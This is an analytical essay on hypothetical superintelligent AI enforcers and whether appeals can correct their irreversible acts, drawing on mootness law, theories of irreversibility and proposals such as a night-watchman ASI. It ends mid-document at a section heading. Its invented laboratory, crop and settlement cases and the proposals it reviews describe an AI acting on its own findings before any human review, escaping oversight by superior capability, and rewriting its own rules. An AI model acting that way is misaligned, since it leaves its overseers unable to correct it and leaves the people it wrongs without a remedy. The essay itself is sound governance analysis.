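# Irreversible enforcement by an AI and the right of appeal

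## The AI enforcer and the appeal that comes too late

An appeal is a request that a second body re-examine a decision and correct it if it was wrong. Legal systems offer appeals because the people who decide first sometimes err, and a person who wins an appeal usually gets a remedy, such as a repaid fine, a restored licence or release from prison. Some acts of enforcement cannot be reversed in this way. If officials demolish a house on Monday and a court rules on Friday that they misread the map, the owner may receive money or a formal finding that the demolition was unlawful, but the ruling comes too late to save the house.

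Several writers on artificial intelligence have suggested giving this sort of power to an AI far more capable than any person, which would enforce a short list of common rules among countries or communities that otherwise run their own affairs. An *AI enforcer* here means an AI system with authority to act on its own finding that someone has broken a common rule. No such system exists. The proposals consist of two essays, an academic analysis, and a draft agreement that leaves enforcement to states, so the evidence on how enforcement goes wrong has to come mostly from law, philosophy and the record of states. That evidence may not fully apply to an AI enforcer, which might make fewer mistakes than a government and would probably act much faster. The speed matters because hearing an appeal takes time.

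The definition leaves out the more modest AI agents proposed in *Treaty-Following AI*, which carry out a government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent polices only its own conduct. If it refuses wrongly, the government loses some time, and a body with the power to interpret the treaty (the article discusses arbitral and adjudicatory ones) can correct the misreading before the government tries again.

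### Finding, acting and reviewing

Adjudication means deciding whether someone broke a rule, by establishing what happened and whether the rule covers it. Enforcement, in the strict sense, is the act that follows, such as a demolition or a seizure. In a review, a court, tribunal or panel separate from the enforcer (the *reviewer*) considers afresh whether the finding was right and whether the rules allowed that particular measure.

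In most legal systems, different people judge a case and enforce the decision, and time passes between the two. A police officer who stops a crime in progress is an exception, because the officer judges and acts in the same moment. A court may review the result months later. An AI enforcer would normally judge and act at once, with any review coming afterward.

The combination is dangerous because people can take back a finding much more easily than an act. A finding is a statement, and a reviewer can cancel it with another statement, even years later. Some acts are nearly as easy to cancel, since an enforcer that has locked a building can unlock it. Others are *irreversible*, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, or that undoing them would be so expensive or slow that it would defeat the purpose. Lawyers call a case *moot* when no ruling could any longer give the parties effective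 relief. If an enforcer carries out an irreversible measure minutes after its finding, the case may be moot before the accused has found a lawyer.

Other checks resemble an appeal without being one. A panel can decide in advance what an unclear rule means, voters or governments can amend the rules, and some human body may have the power to switch the enforcer off. These are all worth having, but none of them determines whether the enforcer was right about a particular laboratory on a particular day, or gives anything back to the people it was wrong about.

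Deliberate misuse is another reason to have a separate reviewer, besides honest error. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that the companies that develop AI agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others for business reasons, and that authoritarian governments could turn them on dissenters. If the enforcer answers only to its operator, the targets of such a policy have nowhere to object. The article also raises the possibility that AI agents could rewrite their rules in real time, which would deprive those rules of the generality and publicity that people expect of law. A reviewer would then have no fixed rule to judge the act against.

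### The proposals

The most direct proposal is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. The name comes from political theory, where the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the concept of a night-watchman state, which only protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. The researcher wants a leading power, or a coalition that might include the United States and China, to build an ASI that does this job on a geopolitical scale. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival ASIs, and would leave ordinary crime to national governments. According to the essay, Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

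The night watchman would have overwhelming force. In the researcher's example, Russia prepares to invade Poland, and the night watchman first warns Russia that it cannot succeed. If Russia carries on, the night watchman will "destroy their weapons without injuring humans". Like a hearing, the warning gives the accused a chance to avoid enforcement, but it mainly helps the guilty. An army can turn back, but laboratory staff wrongly suspected of making a pathogen have nothing to stop doing, and the essay includes no stage at which they could prove their innocence.

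The researcher does want something like a court for unclear rules, in which humans, AIs, or humans with AI help would decide what falls within the night watchman's duties. The ASI might instead resolve ambiguities itself, for example by simulating a panel of people and working out what they would agree on. Changing its duties or retiring it would probably take a consensus of the major powers. In one variant, an American and a Chinese night watchman oversee each other's side, and the researcher leaves open who would settle a disagreement between them. In another, one system decides on an action, a second checks that it falls within the night watchman's duties, and a third carries it out.

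That verification would come before the act, when a check is most useful. As the researcher describes it, though, it tests whether an order is within scope. Stopping the manufacture of a plague clearly is, so an order to demolish a laboratory wrongly suspected of making one would pass unless the verifying system also reviewed the evidence.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) moves the idea into space. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a nightwatchman ASI with a "decisive strategic advantage" in the colony the probe founds, meaning that nobody there could overpower it. The ASI would enforce a universal code (respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, do not create astronomical suffering) and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves as they wish. Forethought, a research organisation, points to a passing mention of such a machine in a supplement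 to *AI 2040*, a plan by the nonprofit AI Futures Project that calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Forethought adds that the idea predates the supplement.

Forethought wants this system to be "unchallengeable" because nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an aggression and prepare a response. A nightwatchman therefore has to prevent violations on the spot. The same distance rules out an appeal to a court on Earth, though Forethought does not explore this consequence. A reviewer would have to be in the colony, and its orders would bind the nightwatchman only if the builders had designed the machine to comply.

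Forethought relies on getting things right the first time instead of on appeals. The nightwatchmen should be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. It is unclear whether harm to an innocent colony counts as a failure here, or only a missed violation does. Forethought concedes that a bug shared by identical nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once, and says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code. Even with those guarantees, a nightwatchman could apply the right rule to the wrong people. Forethought does provide for legitimate authorities to update the code, for instance by a vote, but an update affects only the nightwatchmen's later actions.

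A more sceptical treatment, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), appeared in April 2026. Rost defines a "bounded superintelligent authority" to test the concept against political theory, and does not propose implementing it. The authority is an AI with abilities well beyond those of any human institution. A constitution confines it to a defined role in a specified domain, such as monitoring threats to humanity's survival or verifying that states comply with a treaty. National, regional and local institutions keep all other powers. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the authority, and must periodically reauthorize it. The definition does not fix how much physical force the AI may use. Monitoring would need very little, but resolving failures of coordination between states, another of his examples, might need a lot.

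The power to suspend or dissolve applies to the institution, so using it the day after a wrongful demolition would prevent further ones but not remedy the first. Rost also doubts that it would work at all, since a formal override is of little use to people who can't in practice use it against an agent that outperforms them.

Rost's account of accountability bears more closely on appeals. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's reasoning can still question its governors and replace them, so one weak check leaves the others intact. Rost argues that with a radically more capable agent, transparency, the duty to answer questions and the threat of sanctions all fail together, because each requires overseers who can judge the agent's performance for themselves. Reviewers who cannot do so would tend to approve whatever they could not follow. This seems too pessimistic for some disputes. Human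 scientists can establish whether a freezer contains a banned pathogen by taking samples, without following the AI's reasoning, provided that the freezer still exists. Rost himself thinks that independent review could hold the AI to the boundaries of its mandate, and treats this as a hard problem of a familiar kind.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft agreement from a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under it, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development and enforce the halt themselves, without an AI enforcer. It is relevant here because it is the only one of the four that provides for someone to review particular acts of force after they happen.

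Article XII allows a state to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the agreement. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of AI chips and military strikes on hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state must first try milder means such as sanctions. In one of its definitions, the agreement presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, which makes it easier to conclude that someone is trying to build it.

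Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes, hoping that states will wait for a ruling before they act. A state that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. They concede that no agreement can hold back a state that thinks its security is at stake. After each Protective Action, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council may impose extra monitoring on the state responsible, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. But the articles on disputes and Protective Actions do not require anyone to rebuild what the action destroyed or to compensate the owners. The Council decides by consensus, so either founding member could apparently block a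 finding against itself.

Neither this agreement nor the AI enforcers exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as an example of what states might sign. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published it in conference proceedings in July, they still judged that the political will was lacking.

### Three invented cases

Nobody has built an AI enforcer, so the examples have to be invented. Suppose several communities have accepted a few common rules, an AI enforcer to uphold them and a human reviewer to hear appeals.

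In the laboratory case, the enforcer concludes that the staff are making a pathogen that the common rules ban, and decides to demolish the building. The staff insist that they are working on a harmless relative of it. The best evidence of who is right is inside the building the enforcer plans to demolish.

In the crop case, a farming community has engineered a new plant, and the enforcer finds that it would spread and ruin harvests elsewhere, which a common rule forbids. The enforcer orders the destruction of all the seeds and of the design files that anyone could use to make the plant again. The growers agree about what they have made but deny that it would spread, so the case depends on a forecast. Their loss depends heavily on the files, because a single surviving copy might let them recreate the crop after a successful appeal.

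In the settlement case, 2,000 people live on land that, by the enforcer's reading of the rules, belongs to a neighbouring community. The enforcer plans to move them all. The residents say it has misread the boundary. If they win an appeal after the move, they can in principle return, but their houses may be gone by then and some of their neighbours will have made lives elsewhere.

Only the laboratory comes with numbers. They are invented, in arbitrary units of harm, and they estimate nothing about real laboratories.

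| Quantity (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the laboratory is guilty | 0.8 |
| Cost of demolishing it if it is innocent | 100 |
| Harm a guilty laboratory does if it keeps running through a 30-day appeal | 40 |
| Harm a guilty laboratory does in those 30 days under seal | 5 |
| Cost of sealing it, guilty or not | 3 |
| Cost of finally releasing it if it is guilty | 500 |

Releasing a guilty laboratory for good does five times as much harm as demolishing an innocent one. A reviewer who wanted to minimize expected harm, meaning each harm multiplied by its probability, would therefore release the laboratory only if the evidence brought the chance of guilt below one in six. At that point 500 times the chance of guilt equals 100 times the chance of innocence. The chance of guilt starts at 0.8, so the staff would need strong evidence to bring it that low.

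An appeal may come too late to save a laboratory. Suppose the enforcer can only demolish at once or leave the laboratory running until the reviewer rules, the reviewer always rules correctly, and demolishing a guilty laboratory does no harm. Suppose also that demolishing an innocent laboratory does 100 units of harm, and leaving a guilty one running until the ruling does 40. Of 100 laboratories facing evidence this strong, 80 would be guilty and 20 innocent. Demolishing all of them does 20 × 100 = 2,000 units of harm, or 20 per laboratory. Leaving all of them running does 80 × 40 = 3,200, or 32 per laboratory. Under these assumptions, demolition does less harm whenever the chance of guilt exceeds 100/140, about 0.71.

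An enforcer that followed this arithmetic in good faith would always demolish before the appeal. The owners of the 20 innocent laboratories could still appeal, but the reviewer would have no building to return to them. The calculation omits the option of sealing a laboratory, which costs 3, preserves the building and the evidence, and cuts the harm a guilty laboratory can do during the appeal from 40 to 5.

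## What makes an action irreversible

Sealing the laboratory is reversible in that the enforcer can unlock the door if the staff win their appeal, but the staff never get back the 30 days they spent locked out. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in this sense, because time runs one way. A government can tear up a highway it built in May, for example, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else that month.

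The observation is correct but does not help anyone judge enforcement, because it applies equally to sealing a laboratory and to demolishing it. Sunstein traces the difficulty to how people describe acts. Nobody can reverse "locking the staff out during June" once July comes, but the enforcer can reverse "depriving the staff of their laboratory" by opening the door. People who appeal usually have the broader description in mind. They want the laboratory back, and most could bear losing a month.

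### Cost, time and purpose

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. He identifies what each sense applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The thermodynamic sense covers practically everything, since no real process on an everyday scale is completely reversible, so it would again put sealing and demolition in the same class. Doctors generally call a condition irreversible when no treatment can restore the lost function. Economists apply the word to spending that the spender cannot recover. A firm gets nothing back from an advertising campaign but can resell its office equipment at a loss, so in economics reversibility comes in degrees.

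In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 scientific articles in which one or both concepts played a substantial part. About three-quarters contained no definition. Some researchers used "irreversible" to mean a permanent change, such as extinction. Others meant a change that would not reverse within some period, such as a human lifetime, but might over a longer one.

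The earlier definition, under which excessive cost or delay can make an act irreversible, is relative in this way. What counts as excessive depends on what the people who lost something want it back for. Suppose a rebuilt laboratory is worth 60 units to its owners, and only if it opens within a year. One builder offers to finish in three months for 90 units, and another in two years for 40. The first is too expensive and the second too slow, so the demolition is irreversible for these owners. If the laboratory were worth 100 units to them, the first offer would be worth accepting and the same demolition would be reversible. The cost limit has to depend on what restoration is worth to the owners, not on what they can afford, because otherwise the same demolition would count as more reversible if its victims were richer.

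Someone also has to choose the time scale. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In its sixth, natural recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". The older definition would give odd results for a fast AI enforcer. If it sealed a thousand buildings in a second and needed an hour to unlock them, the sealing would count as irreversible. The newer definition avoids this but doesn't specify whose interest sets the time scale. The appellants have the best claim to set it, since they are asking for something back. But if they could define their purpose however they liked, they could ask for a particular room on a morning that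 has already passed, and every act would count as irreversible. A reviewer would have to ask what people in their position ordinarily want from winning an appeal.

Any relative definition gives different answers in different circumstances. This is a problem for medical definitions of death, which often require an irreversible loss of function. Egonsson (2009), in *Death and irreversibility*, notes that the possibilities of reversal always depend on circumstance, which seems to make death relative. Cole, in *The reversibility of death*, argues that the irreversibility condition is ambiguous and has unacceptable consequences on any plausible reading. Relativity is less of a problem for a rule about enforcement, which only requires predicting what a successful appeal could achieve. A very capable AI enforcer might rebuild in a week what would take human builders two years, which would make many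 demolitions reversible. But this would help the owners only if somebody could make the AI rebuild.

### Seriousness, options and unique losses

Sunstein distinguishes several things people mean when they call a loss irreversible. Some of these meanings are mainly about how serious the loss is. Permanence makes a grave loss worse, but a permanent loss can be trivial, like losing a wisdom tooth. Closing a town's only port for a month may hurt people more than felling an old tree they can never replace. An enforcer that only counted its irreversible acts, without considering how serious they were, would misjudge both the closure and the felling.

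Sunstein takes the economic idea of irreversibility from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a virgin redwood forest. If the officials do not yet know what the forest is worth but expect to learn more, it makes sense to pay something to wait. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*.

Suppose the crop is worth 100 units to the growers if it is harmless, and the enforcer puts the chance of that at 0.3. The enforcer could destroy every copy of the design files, or place one in secure custody while the reviewer has the plant tested. If the tests would settle the question and nobody could leak the copy, keeping it is worth up to 0.3 × 100 = 30 units. If no test could change anyone's mind, the enforcer would destroy the copy anyway, and keeping it would be worth nothing. Keeping the copy therefore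 has value only because the reviewer may learn something the enforcer did not know.

Sunstein's other main idea is that some losses are unique. People who mourn an extinct species do not see it as lost money that a large payment could replace. He adds that unique things need not be infinitely valuable, because people constantly trade them against other things. Irreversibility also does not always count against acting. In his example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions may mean more nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. If the laboratory really is making a plague, the deaths it causes will be as irreversible as anything the enforcer does to the building.

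### Stopping, undoing, replacing and paying

A person who wins an appeal may get something even when nobody can undo the act. Someone may be able to stop the act partway, undo its effects, replace what was lost with an equivalent, or pay the person enough to leave them no worse off in their own view. It helps to consider these separately, because any one may be possible when the other three are not.

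Suppose an enforcer is burning a family's letters. It can stop after any page, but nobody can restore or replace the burnt pages, and the family would not accept any amount of money as compensation. An execution is irreversible in the same way, which is why it comes up so often in arguments about correcting mistakes.

Suppose an electronic lock shuts a community out of its only shrine. The bolt closes too fast for anyone to intervene, and no other building or payment would satisfy the worshippers if the shrine stayed shut. The enforcer can still undo the lockout by opening the lock.

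Medicine that can't be restored may still be easy to replace. If an enforcer on a remote island incinerates a patient's supply, those vials are gone. Money won't help the patient, because nobody on the island sells the drug, but an identical batch flown in that evening would work just as well.

In the last example, a dealer bids for a painting, intending to resell it, and the enforcer wrongly blocks the bid in the final second of the auction. The sale to someone else is final, and the painting is unique. But the dealer only wanted the profit, so paying the dealer that amount compensates for the loss.

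Definitions that treat replacing something as reversing its loss can mislead. *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint on AI governance, treats harm as effectively irreversible when restoring "functional equivalence" is not feasible within a time that matters for governance. By that standard, the loss of a medicine is reversible if an equivalent can be supplied in time, which seems right. But an enforcer could also demolish a family's house, give them another of the same size and claim to have reversed the demolition, even though the family may have wanted the old one. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. For example, a reviewer can't always tell whether a family that refuses every offer is sincere or bargaining.

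### The laboratory, the crop and the settlement

After the demolition, contractors can rebuild the laboratory, suppliers can send the same instruments, and money can cover salaries and lost grants. But nobody can restore the cultures that the staff developed over several years. Some of the staff will have taken other jobs, and those who stay will spend years repeating their work. The demolition may well be reversible if the owners want a working laboratory, but probably not if they want to finish the study they had under way. A reviewer would have to treat the demolition as several losses, some of them reversible, and decide how much each one matters.

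For the crop, a surviving copy of the design files may not be enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a nuclear weapon depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people cannot fully write down, like riding a bicycle. If designers stop working and train no successors, that skill dies with them. Nuclear weapons will then, in a qualified sense, have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing than to copying.

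The slow spread of the first bomb design supports this. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers tried simply to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. British designers also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the first bomb. Part of the Soviet delay, however, came from the difficulty of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly.

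Unlike bombs, seeds reproduce, so a grower with a handful of surviving seeds may need only ordinary farming skill to grow the crop again. Tacit knowledge matters mostly when only the files survive and someone has to re-engineer the plant. If there is only an even chance that anyone could still do that, the copy in custody is worth at most 15 units instead of 30. An AI that could turn the files into plants might restore much of that value, provided the growers had access to it.

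*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a nuclear weapons programme as a network of materials, skills, shared meanings and institutions. Ritchie uses a scale of irreversibility based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At the low end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps their components and the rest of the programme. Near the high end, it also gives up the means of production. Ritchie thinks a determined state could probably rearm even then, so he looks for ways to maximise irreversibility rather than guarantee it.

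Ritchie asks how the removal of a dangerous technology can last, and whatever makes it last will also make the mistaken removal of a harmless one last. An enforcer that carried out a ban thoroughly by destroying the seeds, the files and the growers' expertise would leave a reviewer very little to restore. Ritchie also distinguishes the capacity to reverse a removal from the intention to do so. Growers who win an appeal after ten years may have seeds and permission to plant them, but their customers and their own children may have lost interest.

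In the settlement case, the action may be reversible for each resident but not for the community. Any one of the 2,000 people can move back if the land is free and someone pays. But the community also consists of things no resident has alone, such as a school with enough pupils and neighbours who look after each other's children. Many families may want to return only if enough others do, and the reviewer cannot reasonably order the others to come. Rebuilding the houses may not restore the community either. Sunstein discusses the view that an artificial watercourse cannot replace a wild river that people value for its history, and former residents might feel the same about a newly built copy of their village.

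### Delay and accumulation

An act that is reversible on the day it happens may become irreversible later. Suppose the enforcer locks the shrine 20 days before a festival that the community holds once in a generation, and the appeal takes 30 days. The lock can still be opened easily, but the worshippers have missed the festival, which is what they most wanted the shrine for. Similarly, sealing the laboratory for 30 days preserves nearly everything, but after three years the cultures may be dead and the staff gone, even if no one has touched the building.

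Other people also adapt to the new situation, which makes them reluctant to reverse it. American law requires officials to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. In a 1989 case about this duty, which Sunstein discusses, the appeals judge Stephen Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have barely started. A study that arrives late may therefore change nothing, even if it shows that the project was a mistake. An AI enforcer might not be reluctant, but human reviewers probably would be, sometimes with good reason. If the neighbouring community has moved onto the settlement's land and built houses there before the residents win their appeal, returning the land means evicting a second group of people.

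Small steps, like delay, can lead to a change that is practically irreversible. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that its concentration can keep rising while yearly emissions hold steady or even fall. No single year's emissions look decisive, but their combined effect is practically irreversible. Buhr and colleagues also describe systems with *hysteresis*, in which returning the pressure to its old level does not restore the old state and a larger change is needed.

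Suppose the enforcer moves 50 of the settlement's 2,000 residents away each month, and the school closes when fewer than 800 remain but needs 1,200 to reopen. These figures are invented too. After 24 months, 800 people are left and the school is still open. The 25th order reduces the number to 750, and the school closes. Cancelling that order brings back only 50 of the 450 people needed to reopen the school, and the enforcer took nine months to move that many.

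Suppose an AI agent orders people to leave a village of 2,000 in groups of 50, and the school closes when the 25th order takes effect. A rule that classified each order separately as reversible or irreversible could allow all 25, since any one group could move back. A reviewer who heard an appeal against only the last order could return those 50 people, but to a village without a school. To keep the school open, the reviewer would have had to compare the population left after each order with the original 2,000 before the 25th took effect.

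## Moot, final and already carried out

A reviewer may turn an appeal away without deciding whether the enforcer was right. If the laboratory's owners appeal after the demolition and the reviewer can only cancel the enforcer's orders, the appeal is moot because cancelling the order would not restore the building. If the owners instead lose their one permitted appeal and find proof of their innocence two years later, when a rule forbids the reviewer to reopen the case, the decision against them is final, whether or not it was right. The settlement's residents might avoid both problems by appealing in time and asking for land the reviewer could give back, but the reviewer might still refuse because other families now live there. American bankruptcy courts call this last situation "equitable mootness", even though the reviewer could still grant relief.

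These obstacles need different solutions. Giving the reviewer wider powers can keep a case from becoming moot, and an exception for new evidence can soften a rule of finality. If a reviewer refuses relief because others have come to depend on the act, ruling sooner or discouraging people from depending on it during an appeal helps.

### When no relief is left

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", so they must dismiss a dispute once it is moot. A case is moot only if the court cannot give the winner "any effectual relief whatever".

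In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities wanted two recordings of conversations between church officials and their lawyers. A judge ordered the court clerk who held the tapes to hand them over. The church appealed but failed to get a stay, and the clerk delivered the tapes while the appeal was pending. The appeal court dismissed the case as moot because the authorities already had the tapes. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. That remedy would be only partial, since the agents had already heard the tapes, but it was enough to keep the appeal from being moot.

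In *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013), a federal judge found that a young girl's habitual residence was Scotland and let her mother take her there. They left within hours. The girl's father, an American soldier, appealed. According to the case summary on FindLaw, the mother argued that the case was moot because the American court had no authority to order the child's return. The Supreme Court answered that she was confusing mootness with the merits, because whether the court had that authority was one of the questions the father was entitled to argue. It also held that the case was not moot just because a Scottish court might ignore an American order. The father's appeal was then heard, and he lost on the merits.

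The Court also worried that if a child's departure ended the appeal, judges would tend to stop children from leaving in every contested case just to protect the appeal. The children would then wait in the wrong country for months. Keeping the appeal alive after a child left made orders blocking departure less necessary.

The same reasoning could help the owners of the demolished laboratory. If the enforcer removed a freezer or copied the research data before the demolition, the reviewer could order it to return the freezer or delete the copies. Either remedy would be small, but the reviewer would first have to decide whether the enforcer had acted lawfully. Mootness therefore depends on what the reviewer may order as well as on what the enforcer has destroyed. A reviewer with power to order rebuilding or payment would seldom have to call a demolition case moot. In American courts, too, a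 claim for money usually prevents a case from becoming moot. The people who set up an AI enforcer and define the reviewer's powers would therefore largely determine how many appeals become moot.

Some appellants find no partial remedy to ask for. Roth (2012), in *Stay Pending Appeal Could Prevent Mootness, D.C. Circ. Says*, describes a nonprofit that owned housing for elderly and disabled people. After Hurricane Katrina badly damaged the housing, the federal housing department moved to foreclose, and a judge refused to stop it. The nonprofit appealed but did not ask either court for a stay. The foreclosure sale had taken place by the time the appeal court considered the case, so the court dismissed the appeal as moot.

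A federal appeal court took a firmer line in 1981 with a government agency that had already built power-line towers across farmland. The landowners argued that the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. The court held that the case could continue after the towers were finished, because a judge could still order the agency to take them down. Otherwise, it reasoned, an agency could ignore the law, build quickly and claim that the dispute was over. This reasoning helps more against wrongful building than against wrongful demolition, because it is simpler to order an agency to remove a tower than to restore a forest it has cleared.

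### Disputes that return or stop too soon

One exception to mootness in American courts covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The familiar example is *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which Texas argued that the case was moot because the woman challenging its abortion law was no longer pregnant. The Court replied that a pregnancy lasts about 266 days and appeals usually last longer, so a strict mootness rule would prevent almost any such case from reaching it. To use the exception, a person normally has to show that the challenged act ends too soon for a court to review it and that they can reasonably expect to face it again.

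The exception would help the worshippers if the enforcer locked their shrine for three days at every festival, because each lockout would end before the reviewer could rule, but another would follow. The laboratory's owners would have more trouble using it, because the enforcer can demolish a building only once. Unless they rebuild and return to the same research, they cannot show that they expect another demolition. The exception therefore helps least against the most irreversible acts.

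Another exception stops defendants from escaping judgment by suspending the conduct at issue. Without it, a factory could stop polluting just before trial, have the case dismissed and start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man sued over his place on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights in the United States. The government took him off the list, promised not to relist him on the information it then had, and argued that the case was over. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this was not enough, because the government could still list him again for doing the same sort of thing. An AI enforcer that unlocked the shrine the day before a hearing would similarly have to show that it would not lock the shrine again for the same reason.

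Canadian courts have more freedom to hear moot cases. In *Borowski v. Canada* (1989), an anti-abortion campaigner argued that the abortion law was so permissive that it violated the rights of the fetus. Before the Supreme Court of Canada heard his case, it struck down the same law in another case for being too restrictive. The judges in *Borowski* first asked whether a concrete dispute still existed. They found that it did not, and then considered whether to hear the case anyway. The factors in that second decision include whether the parties will still argue both sides properly, whether the question is worth the court's time, and whether answering it would intrude on the legislature. The court unanimously declined to hear his appeal.

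A reviewer with this discretion could rule on the demolition even if it could not restore anything, and its ruling might guide the enforcer in later cases. But it could also decline to rule. Whether the laboratory's owners got a ruling would depend on how useful the reviewer thought it would be to other people, whereas under the American test it would depend on whether the ruling would do anything for the parties themselves.

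### Setting aside the earlier ruling

When a case becomes moot during an appeal, the party that lost in the lower court can no longer challenge the decision. American appeal courts therefore normally set the decision aside, which lawyers call *vacatur*. They do this to stop an unreviewed ruling from binding the parties in later disputes, without finding that the ruling was wrong.

Vacatur could matter a good deal to the staff of an accused laboratory. Suppose a first panel upholds the enforcer's finding that they made a banned pathogen, and the enforcer then demolishes the building, which makes their further appeal moot. If the finding stood, it might bar them from working anywhere else. Vacatur would remove it, although no one would have declared them innocent.

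Vacatur can also erase a ruling against the enforcer, and the enforcer's own act may have made the case moot. The Second Circuit faced this problem in *Hassoun v. Searls* (2020). Adham Hassoun had served a prison sentence for offences that included conspiring to murder people overseas. In October 2017 the government put him in immigration detention, but had trouble finding a country that would take him. After a judge ruled that the ordinary detention law no longer covered him, the government invoked a regulation on detainees who pose security or terrorism concerns. A judge held the regulation void in December 2019 and ordered his release in June 2020. The government appealed and obtained a stay on 16 July, so Hassoun remained in detention. Five days later it removed him to another country, and both sides agreed that the appeal was moot.

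Hassoun wanted the ruling against the regulation to stand because the government itself had made the case moot. The Second Circuit vacated the ruling. Under its test, an appellant forfeits vacatur if it made the case moot on purpose, and the court found no evidence that the government had. Immigration law required the government to remove Hassoun, and officials had been looking for a country to take him for years. The judges also cited an earlier prison case, which held that officials might hinder routine transfers if each one took away their chance to overturn a ruling.

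A test of motive works poorly for a body whose main job is to enforce. Suppose a first panel rules that the common rules do not allow the enforcer to move the settlement over a disputed boundary. The enforcer appeals to a higher panel, but moves everyone under a different rule before that panel meets. It could truthfully say that it was doing its duty. Under the reasoning in *Hassoun*, the higher panel might vacate the first panel's ruling, and the next settlement in the same position would have to win the argument again.

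A stricter rule would let a ruling against the enforcer stand whenever the enforcer's own act made the case moot, whatever its motive. The government's objection in *Hassoun* also applies to this rule, because an enforcer might have to choose between an urgent duty and its right to appeal. A mistaken ruling could therefore stand. But the enforcer would appear before the same reviewers again and could ask them to reconsider the point, while the residents might never have another chance.

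### Bator's case for ending review

Courts also refuse appeals that could still do some good. A new ruling could free a prisoner who has used up every appeal, but a rule of finality may prevent any court from issuing that ruling. The best-known defence of such rules is a 1963 *Harvard Law Review* article by Paul Bator, a Harvard law professor. Bator was writing about habeas corpus, the procedure by which American federal courts can re-examine the detention of people convicted in state courts. He asked why a federal judge should decide a question again if a state court had already decided it fairly.

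Bator pointed out that no court can be certain it has found the truth. A second court that disagrees with the first may be the one that is mistaken, and a third could be wrong too. If the mere possibility of error justified another hearing, no case would ever end, so the law has to make some court's decision final. Bator therefore wanted later courts to ask whether the earlier procedure was good enough to make a correct result likely. A federal court should step in if the state gave the prisoner no full and fair chance to argue the point in its courts, and otherwise review should stop.

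Bator raised several other objections to endless review. It takes up time that judges could spend on other cases. A trial judge who expects someone else to make the real decision may become less conscientious. He also thought that punishment deters and reforms people better when it is settled, and that everyone involved eventually needs to stop arguing.

In the same year, Justice William Brennan wrote for the Supreme Court that ordinary ideas of finality have no place when someone's life or liberty is at stake and they claim a violation of their constitutional rights. Henry Friendly, a federal judge who shared much of Bator's view, argued in 1970 that a prisoner with a credible claim of innocence should get another hearing even if the first trial was fair. This exception addresses a gap in Bator's test, since a good procedure sometimes convicts an innocent person.

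DNA testing later made the gap hard to ignore. Since 1989, tests on evidence officials had kept have cleared hundreds of American prisoners, many of them after a full trial and several appeals. A second court often has a stronger claim to be right than the first when it has better evidence, but not when it looks at the same evidence.

A highly accurate AI enforcer would strengthen Bator's argument. Suppose it makes 1,000 findings and 10 are wrong. Everyone appeals, and a human reviewer decides each case afresh, getting 95% right whether the enforcer was right or wrong. On average, the reviewer corrects 9.5 of the 10 errors but wrongly overturns 49.5 of the 990 correct findings, so review increases the number of mistakes from 10 to 50.

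The reviewer can avoid this by overturning a finding only on strong evidence. If it then corrects 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly overturns 2 correct findings, 6 mistakes remain instead of 10. The reviewer is still less accurate than the enforcer overall, but it learns things from the appellants that the enforcer did not know. These figures are invented, and the second set assumes that strong evidence is available in most of the cases where the enforcer erred, although a demolition may destroy that evidence.

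### How a bankruptcy plan overtakes an appeal

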